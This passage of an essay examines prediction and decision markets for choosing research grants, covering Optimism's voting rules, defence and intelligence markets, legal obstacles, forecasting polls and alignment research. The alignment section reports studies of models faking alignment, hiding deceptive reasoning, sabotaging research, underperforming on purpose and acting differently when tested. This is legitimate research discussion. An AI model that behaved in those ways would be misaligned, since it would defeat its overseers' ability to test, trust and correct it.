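Investors are betting on the judges' verdict, so anything that distorts the verdict also distorts the share price. Briman and colleagues showed that in all four of Optimism's early rounds, a badgeholder could sometimes get closer to the result she wanted by voting dishonestly. The second round, for example, averaged everyone's votes. Suppose one of two voters thinks project A deserves 75% of the money and project B 25%, while the other would give everything to B. If both vote honestly, A gets 37.5%. If the first voter instead gives everything to A, it gets 50%, which is closer to the 75% she thinks it deserves.

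They recommend a rule that adds imaginary ballots to the real ones, takes the median for each project, and adjusts the imaginary ballots until the medians add up to the budget. With more than two projects, no voter can gain by exaggerating under this rule. In simulations based on the fourth round, in which 108 badgeholders divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects, it was harder to manipulate than the rules Optimism had used. It was about as fair as the median rules of the third and fourth rounds and matched projects' true value about as well, but the rules of the first two rounds matched true value better. It also can't make voters impartial, because someone who wants all the money to go to a friend can honestly vote for that.

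*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study that the Optimism Foundation partly funded, examines how voters can raise their favourite projects' scores by cooperating. Optimism's first round scored each project by adding up the square root of the tokens it received from each voter. A voter who gives 100 tokens to her favourite adds 10 to its score. If two such voters with different favourites each split their tokens equally between both projects, each project gains 2 × √50, or about 14. With median scoring, a single vote can change the result sharply. If four voters give a project nothing and four give it 100 tokens, the median is 50, but one more vote of nothing reduces it to zero.

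Yu and colleagues prefer the square-root rule, with a change of voters between rounds to discourage deals. In their simulations, groups of colluding projects distorted the results far more under the mean and median rules (scores above 9,000) than under the square-root rule (about 0.25). This comparison is weaker evidence for the square-root rule than it seems, because by their formula a score above 9,000 means that the colluding projects took about half the money or more. Under the mean rule, that can happen only if about half the voters join in, and a group that large would be a problem under any rule.

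Neither analysis includes investors, who would give judges another reason to cheat. In the mini-grants trial, Chen was an investor in Manifolio, one of its judges and one of the people paying the reward. Alexander allowed this, partly because the trial was a test run but mostly because Chen was giving away more than he stood to gain. A permanent scheme would need to stop judges from owning shares.

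### Compared with conditional markets

Investors' money goes to the researcher and isn't returned, which removes two of the problems with conditional markets. An investor who pays too much for a weak project loses money, so she can't profit by pushing it ahead of a better one. Decision selection bias also disappears, because her purchase funds the project and she doesn't have to guess what a panel's approval would reveal about it. Assurance contracts bring these problems back to a small degree, because an investor whose commitment counts only when enough others join may skip reading the proposal and rely on them to be careful.

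A founder can still mislead other investors by having friends or relatives buy shares at a high price. The money stays within the group, so this is cheaper than keeping a price artificially high in a betting market, where other traders can sell to the manipulator.

Share prices also don't show the effect of funding. Investors would buy shares in a famous laboratory's project that was going ahead anyway, unless the judges reduced the reward to allow for that. Alexander tried to do this for the university classes by assuming that half the committed students would have found the movement without the classes. A funder using conditional markets can estimate what would happen without its funding before it decides, by running a second market on each project.

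The greatest weakness is that investors' returns depend on the later judge. Investors usually have only a funder's promise to pay for work it likes, whereas a contract in a conditional market names a measure and a date. The funder might get a more cautious director or lose interest in the subject, and investors will want a higher return to cover that risk. Having several funders reduces the risk. A reader of the trial's results suggested that judges could also publish their first impressions of each project, but Alexander replied that with 500 applications this would take longer than awarding the grants directly. A funder could make its promise more credible by stating exactly what it will pay for, but it would then have to define success in advance, as it would for a prize.

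## Why research funders have rarely used these markets

Hardly any research funders have used a betting market to help choose their grants, though Hanson's ideas have been around for more than thirty years. The closest attempts were by US defence and intelligence agencies and by companies. Most of their markets forecast political events, sales or new technology rather than the results of proposed studies, so they are only indirect evidence about research funders. But they show why organisations that had already paid for a market often stopped using it.

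### What agencies and companies tried

| Market | What people traded on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Policy Analysis Market (2001–2003) | Instability in the Middle East | The Pentagon cancelled it before it opened |
| GE's Imagination Markets (ten by 2009) | Employees' ideas for products and technology | In one market, the top idea won $50,000 of research funding |
| Intelligence Community Prediction Market (2010–2020) | World events | Its funding ran out |
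| SciCast (until about 2015) | Advances in science and technology | It lost its main funding |

The Policy Analysis Market began when Michael Foster, who ran the National Science Foundation's quantum computing programme, persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. Hanson, who helped draw up the plans, describes them in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight countries. They could also bet on combinations of events, such as how stable Saudi Arabia would be if American troops left, so the government could have used the prices to compare policies.

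Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference on 28 July 2003 to denounce the project as betting on terrorism. Newspapers called it "grotesque" the next day (Meirowitz and Tucker 2004, *Learning from Terrorism Markets*), and the Pentagon cancelled it. The project's website had given the assassination of Yasser Arafat as an example of a possible bet. Hanson says the team never planned to offer bets on individual attacks, though traders would have forecast the total number of Western casualties from terrorism. The team had limited bets to a few tens of dollars. According to Hanson, nobody in Congress asked whether the accusations were true or whether the team could drop the offending parts.

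The market might not have lasted anyway. The Senate had already voted to defund the office that ran it, because of privacy concerns about a different project. Nextgov's *DOD's misguided bet on the future* (2003) reported that the Pentagon had planned to spend $8 million on the market by 2005, but Hanson says Foster requested that amount and did not receive it.

The intelligence agencies had more success with a market on their classified network. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts there, trading points instead of money. The forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports. But one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a while, then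 handed it back to IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. IARPA's leaders thought their job was to develop new methods, not to run finished ones, and the funding expired in 2020.

IARPA also paid for SciCast, a public market on science and technology, through its *ForeST* programme. In *Announcing: SciCast*, Hanson says it succeeded a market that used the trading system he had been unable to demonstrate nine years earlier. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Forecasts of Significant Science and Technology Events* claims that SciCast had over 10,000 scientists and engineers, more than 700 questions, and accuracy up to 40% better than its benchmarks. But according to Wikipedia's *SciCast* article, the market lost its main IARPA funding, and a sponsor expected in autumn 2015 had not appeared by January 2016.

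In an article he co-wrote for Lawfare, a website about national security law, Horowitz counted a dozen forecasting programmes that DARPA and IARPA started between 2008 and 2018, nearly all of which ended despite promising results. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blamed bureaucratic obstacles for the earlier failures and welcomed plans for a new pilot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later urged an incoming administration to resume the work, so the pilot apparently had not secured its future.

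Companies have found it easier to use markets internally. *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (Bell, 2002) reports that Hewlett-Packard's markets consistently beat its official forecasts of printer sales. General Electric went further and used market prices to award research money. In the summer of 2006, one of its energy businesses invited 1,236 employees to trade shares in 40 ideas. *Examining Trader Behavior in Idea Markets* (Spears, LaComb and colleagues, 2009) reports that the idea with the highest average price over the last five trading days won $50,000 of research funding.

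Only 110 people traded in GE's market. Those who had submitted ideas tended to buy many shares in their own ideas at above-average prices, and grant applicants might do the same. In a survey afterwards, participants thought highly of the ideas but disagreed about how well the market had ranked them. Still, this was the fourth of at least ten such markets, so GE presumably thought they were worth repeating.

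### The law

Anyone running a real-money market on science in the United States in 2002 faced a serious legal risk. Courts generally recognised three elements of gambling: a prize, a payment for the chance to win it, and a result that depends mostly on chance. Bell, a law professor who wanted such a market, accepted that it would have the first two elements. He argued that skill could matter more than chance for many scientific questions, such as whether the electron neutrino's mass is above a certain level. But a bet on whether a woman would play in a major professional sports league before 2006 seemed to him to depend much more on luck. The organiser would therefore have to guess how a judge would classify each question.

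Bell thought the reasons for restricting gambling hardly applied to science markets. Bell argued that these markets would measure existing risks rather than create new ones for entertainment, as casinos do, and that their questions would probably resolve too slowly and be too dry to attract compulsive gamblers.

The market might also have fallen under the rules for commodity futures enforced by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which covered contracts for future delivery. Bell argued that a science market could avoid these rules by selling coupons, each redeemable for $1 if a claim proved true, and delivering them to buyers immediately. He admitted that a court might regard this as a trick. If the rules did apply, the most promising exemption was mainly for financial institutions, financial professionals and people with at least $5 million in assets, so it would exclude nearly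 every scientist.

The Iowa Electronic Markets had avoided these problems by getting a letter from the CFTC promising not to take action against them. In return, they had to limit each account to $500. That may be enough to find out what people think about an election, but the laboratory in Hanson's neutrino story needed over $15 million to profit from its experiment. The law is therefore a good explanation of why nobody in the United States built his 1990 scheme.

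The law is a weaker explanation of why funders haven't used markets for advice. Bell saw little legal risk in a market open only to an organisation's own staff, and play money removes the payment that makes a bet count as gambling. Government agencies can have other legal problems. The Policy Analysis Market's team considered running markets inside agencies, but was put off partly by the rules on moving money between agencies. The intelligence agencies later ran a market that used points instead of money, and it still closed. If the law had been the main obstacle, many funders would probably have tried markets with play money or among their own staff.

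Legal prediction markets grew in 2025 and 2026, so if the law had been the main obstacle, funders should now be subsidising scientific questions on the new exchanges. The grant rounds of 2025 give little sign of this. Optimism used play money, and the Uniswap Foundation used a real-money market to fund lending software. A better test would be to search the exchanges' listings for scientific questions subsidised by research funders.

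Legalisation alone might change little, partly for commercial reasons. Bell suggested persuading an exchange already regulated by the CFTC to list scientific questions, but he doubted that these questions would attract enough trading to earn much in fees. Unless a funder covers the cost, an exchange has more reason to offer bets that millions of people care about.

### Paying people to read the proposals

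Even a legal market may not attract traders. In an early trial for the Policy Analysis Market, a dozen students traded with real money for a few days and made only about a dozen trades. Hanson calls this "a serious failure". The team then designed a market maker to trade with participants. In laboratory tests, groups of six traders set 255 prices in five minutes, and the market maker produced more accurate prices than the other trading systems.

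The team set aside $50,000 to subsidise about a hundred basic markets and the combinations between them. Suppose a research funder divided the same amount equally among markets on 100 proposals, using Hanson's logarithmic market maker and opening each market at 50%. A trader who correctly raised a price to 70% could expect to make about $59, which is poor pay for studying a technical proposal. To raise that expected profit to $500, the funder would have to risk losing about $4,200 on each proposal, or $420,000 in total.

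The funder would probably spend much less than that. If one trader makes a correction of this size in each market and trading then stops, the average cost is $500 per proposal, or $50,000 in total. A conditional market needs a larger subsidy for each project, since traders can profit only from projects that are funded. But the funder also pays out only on those projects, so the total can be about the same. For a round of ten $300,000 grants, this would add less than 2% to the cost, though the funder would still need to hold the full $420,000 in reserve.

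Money may therefore be less of a problem than finding people who know enough and have no stake in the result. A narrow field might have only a dozen such people, and the market on chemistry departments attracted just 16 traders from a whole country. This is a good reason not to open a market on every small grant. But a lack of traders doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because sponsors stopped paying for even the busiest markets, SciCast and the intelligence market, which attracted thousands of people.

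### Asking for forecasts without a market

A funder can also ask experts for probabilities without having them trade. From 2010 to 2015, IARPA funded a competition between teams that collected such forecasts. The winners, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, trained their forecasters, put them in groups and gave more weight to the forecasts of those with the best records. Samotin and colleagues say the competition's forecasts were more accurate than the intelligence market's. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank, says the wider evidence is mixed, with markets doing better in some studies and polls in others. Surveys were nearly as accurate as markets at predicting which studies would replicate.

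The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has tested a forecasting method for grants. In *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, Wu and Dworkin recommend asking reviewers how likely a project is to reach each of its goals and how valuable each goal would be. Reviewers would also estimate how likely the goals are to be reached without the funder's money. The funder could then estimate the effect of its funding, as it would with two conditional markets.

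In the autumn of 2023, the federation and the forecasting site Metaculus tried a simpler version on five proposals for new non-profit organisations in the life sciences, each of which would work on a single problem. The team assumed that nobody else would solve these problems, so it did not ask what would happen without funding. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) reports that 19 reviewers completed the exercise, three to six for each proposal. The team told them to assume that a project would receive $50 million over five years.

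Each proposal had two milestones. Reviewers gave the chance of reaching each one before 2031, then scored its scientific and social impact from 1 to 10. Each extra point on the scale means twice as much impact, so a milestone that scores 8 is worth four times as much as one that scores 6. Where the second milestone builds on the first, the expected value of the project is

(chance of the first × value of the first) + (chance of the second × extra value of the second).

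Reviewers of one proposal gave the first milestone an 88% chance of success and an average score of 6.41 for scientific impact. They gave the second a 36% chance and a score of 8.21. When the scores are converted into impact, the first milestone is worth about 85 units and the second about 296, or 211 more. The expected value is 0.88 × 85 + 0.36 × 211, or about 151, and about half of it comes from the harder second milestone.

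If the funder skips this conversion and multiplies the scores themselves by the probabilities, the harder milestone contributes only a tenth of the total. That would bring back much of the bias against risky research that the doubling scale is meant to reduce. The formulas in Wu and Dworkin's paper, taken literally, use the unconverted scores.

Leaving aside complaints about the proposals, two-thirds of the reviewers liked the process or thought it worth pursuing. Some said that giving probabilities made them think more carefully, while others felt they were guessing because the proposals were so short. The pilot awarded no funding and had no comparison group. It shows that reviewers can make these forecasts without much help, but nobody can judge the forecasts' accuracy until 2031 or 2032.

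The lower cost of polls is a good reason for a funder to choose them over markets, but it can't explain why most funders have used neither. Wu and Dworkin found that forecasting of any kind was rare in grantmaking. The only funder they knew of that had publicised its internal forecasts was Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and those forecasts did not directly affect its decisions. The economists Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan, whose work inspired the pilot, were testing a similar method with Novo Nordisk. The intelligence agencies did not switch to polls either. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use the winning team's forecasts in a finished report.

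### Finding an outcome to bet on

Polls and markets both need something to forecast, which GE's market lacked. Its traders earned prizes based on the final prices of their shares, regardless of how the ideas later turned out. Ottaviani (2009), in *The Design of Idea Markets*, calls this a "beauty contest". If traders expect an idea to be popular because it sounds exciting, they will buy it and raise its price, even if they know another idea is better.

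Ottaviani suggested basing part of the payoff on later profits, even if the measure was very rough. Another option was to run two separate markets on the same ideas and pay the traders in each according to the prices in the other. This would make it harder for people to profit by pushing up the price of their own shares. But if both groups expected the same fashionable idea to win, they would still reward each other for choosing it.

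Defining an outcome can be expensive too. The Policy Analysis Market's team hired the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, to judge how unstable each country had been. The company charged so much that the team had to limit the market to the Middle East.

The reviewers in the Federation of American Scientists' pilot had trouble even with concrete milestones. One team planned to screen tens of thousands of genes for their effects on viruses that infect bacteria, and to publish "promising new interactions". A reviewer worried that this vague wording would let the researchers claim success without achieving much, and suggested splitting the milestone into five steps. More precise wording makes a bet easier to judge, but it can also stop researchers from changing their plans as they learn more. Another team, which aimed to reduce antibiotic resistance by 90% in a 300-gallon fish tank,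 had not specified which bacteria it would use, so it could switch if the first strain proved difficult.

The pilot planned to measure the value of a result by asking a new panel to score it in 2032. Most funders could do the same, so they could always find something for traders to bet on. But the traders would be predicting a panel's opinion, and a funder who distrusts panels would gain little from that.

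If measurement is the main obstacle, markets should be most common where results are easy to count, and the record fits this well. Organisations have used them to forecast printer sales, elections, deposits in software and the results of replications, which all have clear outcomes, while basic research usually doesn't. But measurement can't explain why the intelligence market closed, since its questions could be answered and its forecasts were good. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that forecasters had concentrated too much on "asking things that can be measured", and too little on what policymakers needed to know. A research funder might object to a market on citations for the same reason.

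### Whether funders want the answer

Hanson's own explanation, from his 2014 post on Overcoming Bias, is that academia mainly serves to certify that certain people have impressive minds, so that others can associate with them. A market in scientific questions doesn't help with that. Only customers who mainly wanted accurate answers would pay for one, and he thought that they "seem rare today".

A simpler possibility is that officials don't want to give up control or have to explain why they ignored a price. The best evidence comes from interviews about the intelligence market. Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals who knew about it or the forecasting competition how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, then sorted the answers by the obstacles each implied.

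| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had little to gain, or no office was responsible | 15 |
| Decision-makers were not interested in probabilities | 14 |
| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 12 |
| The system was hard to use | 2 |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 2 |

These numbers are rough, because the researchers found most of the interviewees through earlier work on forecasting and counted an obstacle if any one researcher thought an answer related to it. But the first three obstacles were far more common than the last two. One interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another said important decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. A former analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored people without real jobs.

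The same problem affected the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson says the team opened it to the public partly because no single agency was strongly interested in working with them. When the senators attacked it, nobody who expected to use its forecasts seems to have defended it.

Lack of demand fits the record best, because it explains why accurate markets with plenty of traders closed and why funders did not adopt cheap polls instead. But this does not show that Hanson is right about prestige. Intelligence agencies also lost interest in forecasts, and they do not buy analysis in order to associate with brilliant professors. The fear of losing control or being proved wrong could explain both cases. Hanson's explanation may still be true of universities and their donors, but there is little evidence from them either way.

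GE and Optimism did use market prices to award money, but both limited what the prices could decide. GE's sum was small, and its review team had already rejected 22 of the 54 ideas that employees submitted. Optimism's council still chose half the grants in its contest. Officials may be willing to follow a price when they have chosen the options and a mistake would do little harm. If so, a funder is more likely to accept a market for a small part of its budget than for all of it.

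Several interviewees also said that analysts would start using the forecasts if a senior official asked to see them. Fifteen of the 25 favoured requiring analysts to mention the forecasts and explain any disagreement, though others feared that people would treat this as a formality. A research funder could ask the same of its panels. The panel would still make the final decision, but it would have to record why it had backed a project that traders thought would fail, and some managers were thought to fear such records.

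Nobody has shown that markets choose better research grants than panels do, which is also a good reason for funders to hesitate. If this were their main reason, though, more of them would probably have run trials to find out.

Wu proposes a trial that would require very little from funders. The National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would ask some review panels to add a few forecasts to their usual reviews, then award grants in the normal way. Afterwards, the agency would work out which proposals the forecasts would have favoured and, once the funded projects had finished, check how accurate the reviewers had been. The trial would need no traders, subsidy or change in the law, and the agency would keep full control over its grants. An agency that refused to run it would be hard to persuade to open a market. If an agency ran the trial and found the forecasts useful,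 it would have a reason to test whether traders could improve on them.

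## Whether the problems are sharper for alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, including future systems that are more capable than people. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model in a new way, or deliberately give it a flaw, and measure how it behaves. Others work on mathematical theory that may not apply to a real system for years. Still others look for ways to detect misalignment, where a system has acquired goals nobody intended. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay on these options, points out that developers who detect misalignment may not have a good way to respond.

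Alignment research is an obvious place to try decision markets, since many people in the field already use prediction markets. But it is also one of the few fields in which total failure might kill everyone, in which case the bets could not be settled.

### Three student projects

Geodesic, a small research organisation in Cambridge, England, tried a decision market in autumn 2025. It had agreed to mentor students on MARS, a training programme in AI safety research. According to Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application*, the programme combined a week in Cambridge with remote work, and ran from 1 December 2025 to early or mid-February 2026. Geodesic drafted nine proposals in three groups, one for each mentor or pair of mentors, and opened play-money markets on Manifold for about two weeks. The proposal with the best prices in each group would go ahead. Geodesic believed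 this was the first public use of futarchy to choose specific research projects. (General Electric's market of 2006 was open only to employees, who didn't forecast any outcome.)

| Mentors | Winning proposal | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Cameron Tice | Whether a model that pretends to be aligned during training keeps its original goals | Whether the order of training stages affects how far a model hides deceptive reasoning; whether further training can stop a model from sabotaging research |
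| Puria Radmard and Shi Feng | Whether language models can monitor their own internal probabilities | Whether language models have a real model of themselves or only recognise a style |
| Lennie Wells | Whether models learn which tasks humans can oversee well, and confine what they are learning to those tasks | How best to prompt a trusted model to detect sabotage; a public dataset for studying models that underperform; whether models can predict one another's capabilities |

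Traders bet on five outcomes for each proposal. Two were about LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, and three were about a paper on arXiv, a public archive.

| Outcome | Latest date for the result |
|---|---|
| A LessWrong post within six months that gains 50 upvotes in its first month | 1 July 2026 |
| 150 upvotes in that month, if it gains 50 | 1 July 2026 |
| A paper on arXiv within nine months | 1 September 2026 |
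| Acceptance by one of three top machine-learning conferences within six months, if there is a paper | 1 March 2027 |
| Ten citations within a year, if there is a paper | 1 September 2027 |

Geodesic ranked the proposals by the plain average of their five prices. Bolton Bailey, who had set up the coin market on Manifold, noticed that this could favour the wrong project. His example uses only the three outcomes about a paper.

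| | Paper | Accepted, if there is a paper | Ten citations, if there is a paper | Sum of prices | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 80% | 50% | 50% | 180 | 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.6 |
| Project B | 20% | 100% | 100% | 220 | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

Geodesic confirmed that B would win. It wanted a score that people could add up at a glance, and it thought such a case was unlikely because a small team can fairly easily post a paper within nine months. That is probably true of student projects. For riskier research, a funder should multiply each conditional price by the chance that the project produces a paper before adding it to the score.

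A reader asked whether Geodesic would choose some projects at random, as Dynomight had suggested. Geodesic declined, saying that the projects were similar, that the market itself would make the decision, and that the mentors could trade. These are good answers to decision selection bias. Each group was going to get one project anyway, so the choice revealed little, and the mentors' private knowledge could reach the prices. But they don't address the other argument for randomising, that it stops traders from profiting by misleading the market. The project with the highest average always won, and trades on the six losing projects didn't count, so a trader could still gain by pushing the wrong project ahead. A mentor with a favourite could also promote it with play money, though mentors may well do better work on a project they like.

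Another reader worried that if funders reward posts that pass an upvote threshold, people will look for ways to inflate their scores, and the forum's moderators will have to deal with the result. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. JasonB, who answered for the organisers, said that the mentors and students would gain nothing extra from a popular post. Traders who had bet on a high score might want to inflate it, but those who had bet on a low one would want the opposite. Geodesic would also cancel any obviously manipulated market.

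This deals with cheating reasonably well for nine student projects, but less well with the choice of project, because a market on upvotes favours catchy topics even if nobody cheats. JasonB accepted that some ideas might produce posts that spread widely without being good research, and said this was partly why Geodesic had used several measures. But four of the five measures depend on approval or attention from other researchers, so they are likely to favour the same kind of project.

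The trial can provide only weak evidence about whether the market chose well. It will settle at most 15 forecasts, five for each winner, and several of them could depend on one popular paper. Even if all three winners succeed, the losing proposals might have done better. For its main research, Geodesic takes advice from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and looks for simple methods that AI companies could adopt.

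### Bets that nobody can collect

The most important result of alignment research would be a lower chance of catastrophe, so a funder might want to open markets on that chance. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if humanity has survived, and a government bond pays $1 in 2050 either way. A trader can spend the money only if she is alive, so the two are worth the same to her whether she thinks the risk of extinction is 1% or 50%. If everyone reasons this way, the contract will cost as much as the bond, and its price will imply that the risk is zero.

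A catastrophe that leaves survivors is easier to bet on, but the price is still hard to read. If a trader puts the chance of catastrophe at p, and expects a dollar to be worth m times as much to her afterwards as it would be otherwise, the most she will pay for a $1 contract on it is

pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 10%. If money would be half as useful to her after the catastrophe, she will pay 5.3 cents. If she would be poor and desperate, so that a dollar would be worth three times as much to her, she will pay 25 cents. A funder who sees a price of 10 cents can't tell what she believes without knowing how useful she thinks money would be after the catastrophe.

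Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed whether investment could help. If $10 today will grow to $100 by 2050, a trader need only tie up $10 to back a $100 bet. One reader replied that inflation would in effect be infinite if AI killed everyone, so no later payment could be worth as much to him as $50 now. A sceptic could instead give a pessimist $100 today, and she would pay back a larger sum in 2050 if they are both still alive. But that is a loan, and the interest rate would depend on how far the sceptic trusts her to repay as well as on the risk of extinction.

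The forecasting site Metaculus uses scores instead of money, and it asks forecasters to give their true beliefs on questions about extinction. This depends on their honesty. A forecaster who cares about her record does best by predicting survival, because nobody would be left to check her forecast if she were wrong.

Some traders on Manifold have tried cancelling the bets if things go badly. One market asks whether a successful alignment effort will depend on a new approach to building AI. It closes in 2100 and pays only if superhuman AI turns out acceptably and a huge alignment effort is part of the reason, so winners would be able to collect. But the price doesn't measure how likely that good outcome is. A copy of the market also showed only four traders.

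This problem is much worse for alignment than for most sciences. A medical funder can use bets on death rates because most traders will live to collect their winnings. Research on engineered pandemics or nuclear war has the same problem to the extent that it concerns the end of civilisation. But the problem affects only markets on the final goal. A market on an experiment with an existing model can pay its traders long before any catastrophe.

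### Effects too small to see in a price

Suppose traders could collect on bets about extinction, and a $1 million grant would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. With a world population of about eight billion, the grant would save 800,000 lives on average, which would be an excellent use of the money. But a market price can easily move by a percentage point for no good reason, and the effect of the grant is a hundredth of that.

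Averaging prices over many days wouldn't help much. Suppose the price with the grant and the price without it each have a typical random error of one point, and the errors on different days are unrelated. The funder would then need about 80,000 days of prices, or more than 200 years, to reduce the uncertainty in the difference to half the size of the effect.

Traders would also have little reason to make the price more precise. With Hanson's market maker and b set at $1 million, someone who correctly moved the price from 10% to 9.99% could expect to earn less than six cents. If the market opened at 10% and no catastrophe happened, the funder could lose about $105,000. Almost all of that money would pay for traders' views on AI risk in general rather than on the grant.

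Other sciences have this problem too. One cancer grant would move a market on national cancer deaths too little for anyone to notice, so a cancer funder would ask instead whether the drug being studied shrinks tumours. An alignment funder can also choose a more immediate outcome, on which funding can have a large effect.

FutureSearch's *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* applies this approach to 18 AI safety proposals seeking money at the end of July 2026. FutureSearch sells the AI forecasting tool it used, so it has an interest in making the method look useful. For each proposal, the tool estimated the chance that, by the end of 2028, outsiders would do something costly and publicly documented based on the project's new work. It made separate estimates for a donor who gives nothing, part of the money or all of it. If the donor gives nothing, other donors may still fund the project.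 These are some of the estimates.

| Applicant | Outcome | Money sought | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 |
| Apart Research | Two outside groups build on or cite its research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Abram Demski | Two safety groups adopt his theoretical work | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
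| AI Safety Camp | Safety groups adopt two of its projects' outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 10 |
| Timaeus | Two outside groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |

The Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI, is another example of why a funder needs two prices. It has one of the best chances of success if funded, but would probably succeed without this donor. The gains range from 3 to 31 points across the 18 proposals, so a market could plausibly detect most of them. As FutureSearch says, the gains don't show which proposal is best, because the outcomes differ. It also left out projects such as a community workspace because the measure didn't suit them. No one will ever observe the gain for a single project, since the donor either gives the money or doesn't.

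With a near outcome, the size of a grant's effect is no greater obstacle in alignment than elsewhere. Inferring the final outcome from the near one is harder. Doctors have treated enough patients to study how often a drug that shrinks tumours also prolongs life, but alignment researchers can't yet check whether a method that works on current models will work on much more capable ones, so two outside groups may adopt a technique that later fails.

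### Measures that reward the wrong work

Arb Research surveyed alignment publications and concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that researchers can already turn into papers. A market on papers, upvotes or citations would tend to favour the same kind of work.

Measuring success by official recognition creates a similar bias. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* (2026) counts Palisade Research as successful only if at least two congressional or agency documents explicitly refer to its new findings. The tool lowered its estimates slightly because governments and AI companies are reluctant to credit outside safety tools formally. If a company quietly used Palisade's findings to fix a model, the forecast would not count that.

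Some alignment researchers would rather have markets on their own later judgement. *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work*, a LessWrong post apparently from 2022, argues that nearly all the field's markets are about how soon AI will gain new abilities, which rarely helps anyone decide what to work on. The researcher who wrote it wanted to know which recent papers would look right and valuable in a year or two, or whether someone else would prove a certain conjecture if the researcher ignored it. The post suggests that people promise to rank research topics several years later, and that markets be opened on those rankings.

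A reader called tailcalled responded with a market on the Natural Abstractions programme, which is based on the theory that many kinds of mind will arrive at the same simple concepts. tailcalled promised to decide in October 2026 whether the programme had achieved anything important. A copy of the market showed a price of 27% and 29 traders. One commenter thought that subsidising the market might have been a mistake, since nobody seemed to respond to the money. The commenter was tempted to push the price to an extreme "just to see if anyone is even paying attention".

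The question was also hard to define. A trader asked what would happen if the theory's founder, John Wentworth, discovered something useful but then changed direction. tailcalled would count it as an achievement if the old work had pointed to a better direction, but might not if the change was unrelated, and would probably ask Wentworth which it was. tailcalled might also consult Wentworth, among others, about the final verdict. Another user's Manifold market, *In 2025, what 2019-2022 work of AI safety will I think was most significant?*, carried a warning that the answer would be "very subjective".

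Traders in such markets are predicting an opinion, as they are when they bet on a panel's verdict, though the prediction can be useful if the person giving the opinion is deciding what to work on. For broad theories, the reliance on personal judgement is about as bad as in any young science. A market on a conjecture is easier to settle, because whether a proof exists doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

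Experiments can have much clearer outcomes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study by Geodesic's researchers, found that a change to the first stage of a model's training improved its results on tests of alignment, even after later training. Edward James Young and colleagues trained a large model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a specially marked mode, and reported that they could largely confine misalignment to that mode. A funder could open a market on either kind of experiment before the work began and settle it within months.

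However, a model might behave well on such a test only because it recognises that it is being tested. *Alignment Pretraining* discusses models that realise they are in training and pretend to be aligned so that training won't change their preferences. Drugs can't do this, though patients and people in psychology experiments sometimes act differently when they know someone is watching. If a model is pretending, a market could predict its test score accurately and still mislead the funder in the case that matters most.

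Young describes an argument, which he neither endorses nor rejects, that much alignment research makes the world less safe. If companies can't deploy more capable models until those models follow instructions reliably, better alignment methods let them advance faster. A market on whether AI companies will adopt a method would give a high price to one that makes models safer, but also to one that mainly makes them more profitable.

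A funder could add a second set of markets on whether each project will raise models' scores on tests of ability. It would still have to decide how much extra ability was too much, and researchers disagree about that. The problem is therefore sharper than in most sciences when companies can put a method straight into their products. It is probably milder for work on detecting sabotage, and it may not arise for years in theoretical work.

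### Traders who can decide the result

In any narrow field, few experts have no stake in its grants. In alignment, the best-informed traders often work for the few companies that build the most capable models, and they may be able to influence the outcome as well as predict it. Suppose a contract pays if two AI companies document their use of a new tool, as in FutureSearch's forecast for a research group called Transluce. An employee could buy the contract, then recommend the tool to a colleague who writes her company's reports.

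In *Well capitalized prediction markets for measuring AI's economic impacts*, Fradkin and Karger consider barring employees of leading AI companies from their proposed markets. A ban would prevent some abuse, but in a market on alignment methods it would also exclude the people who know whether a method works on the newest models.

Large funders are in a similar position. A project's chance of success without a grant depends heavily on whether another funder will pay for it, which that funder's staff know. One Manifold market asked what share of the proposals from a Cambridge research programme would get an offer from Open Philanthropy. Researchers submitted eight, and a later update listed two acceptances, three rejections, two pending decisions and one unknown. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could have traded in this market with far better information than anyone who had only read the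 proposals.

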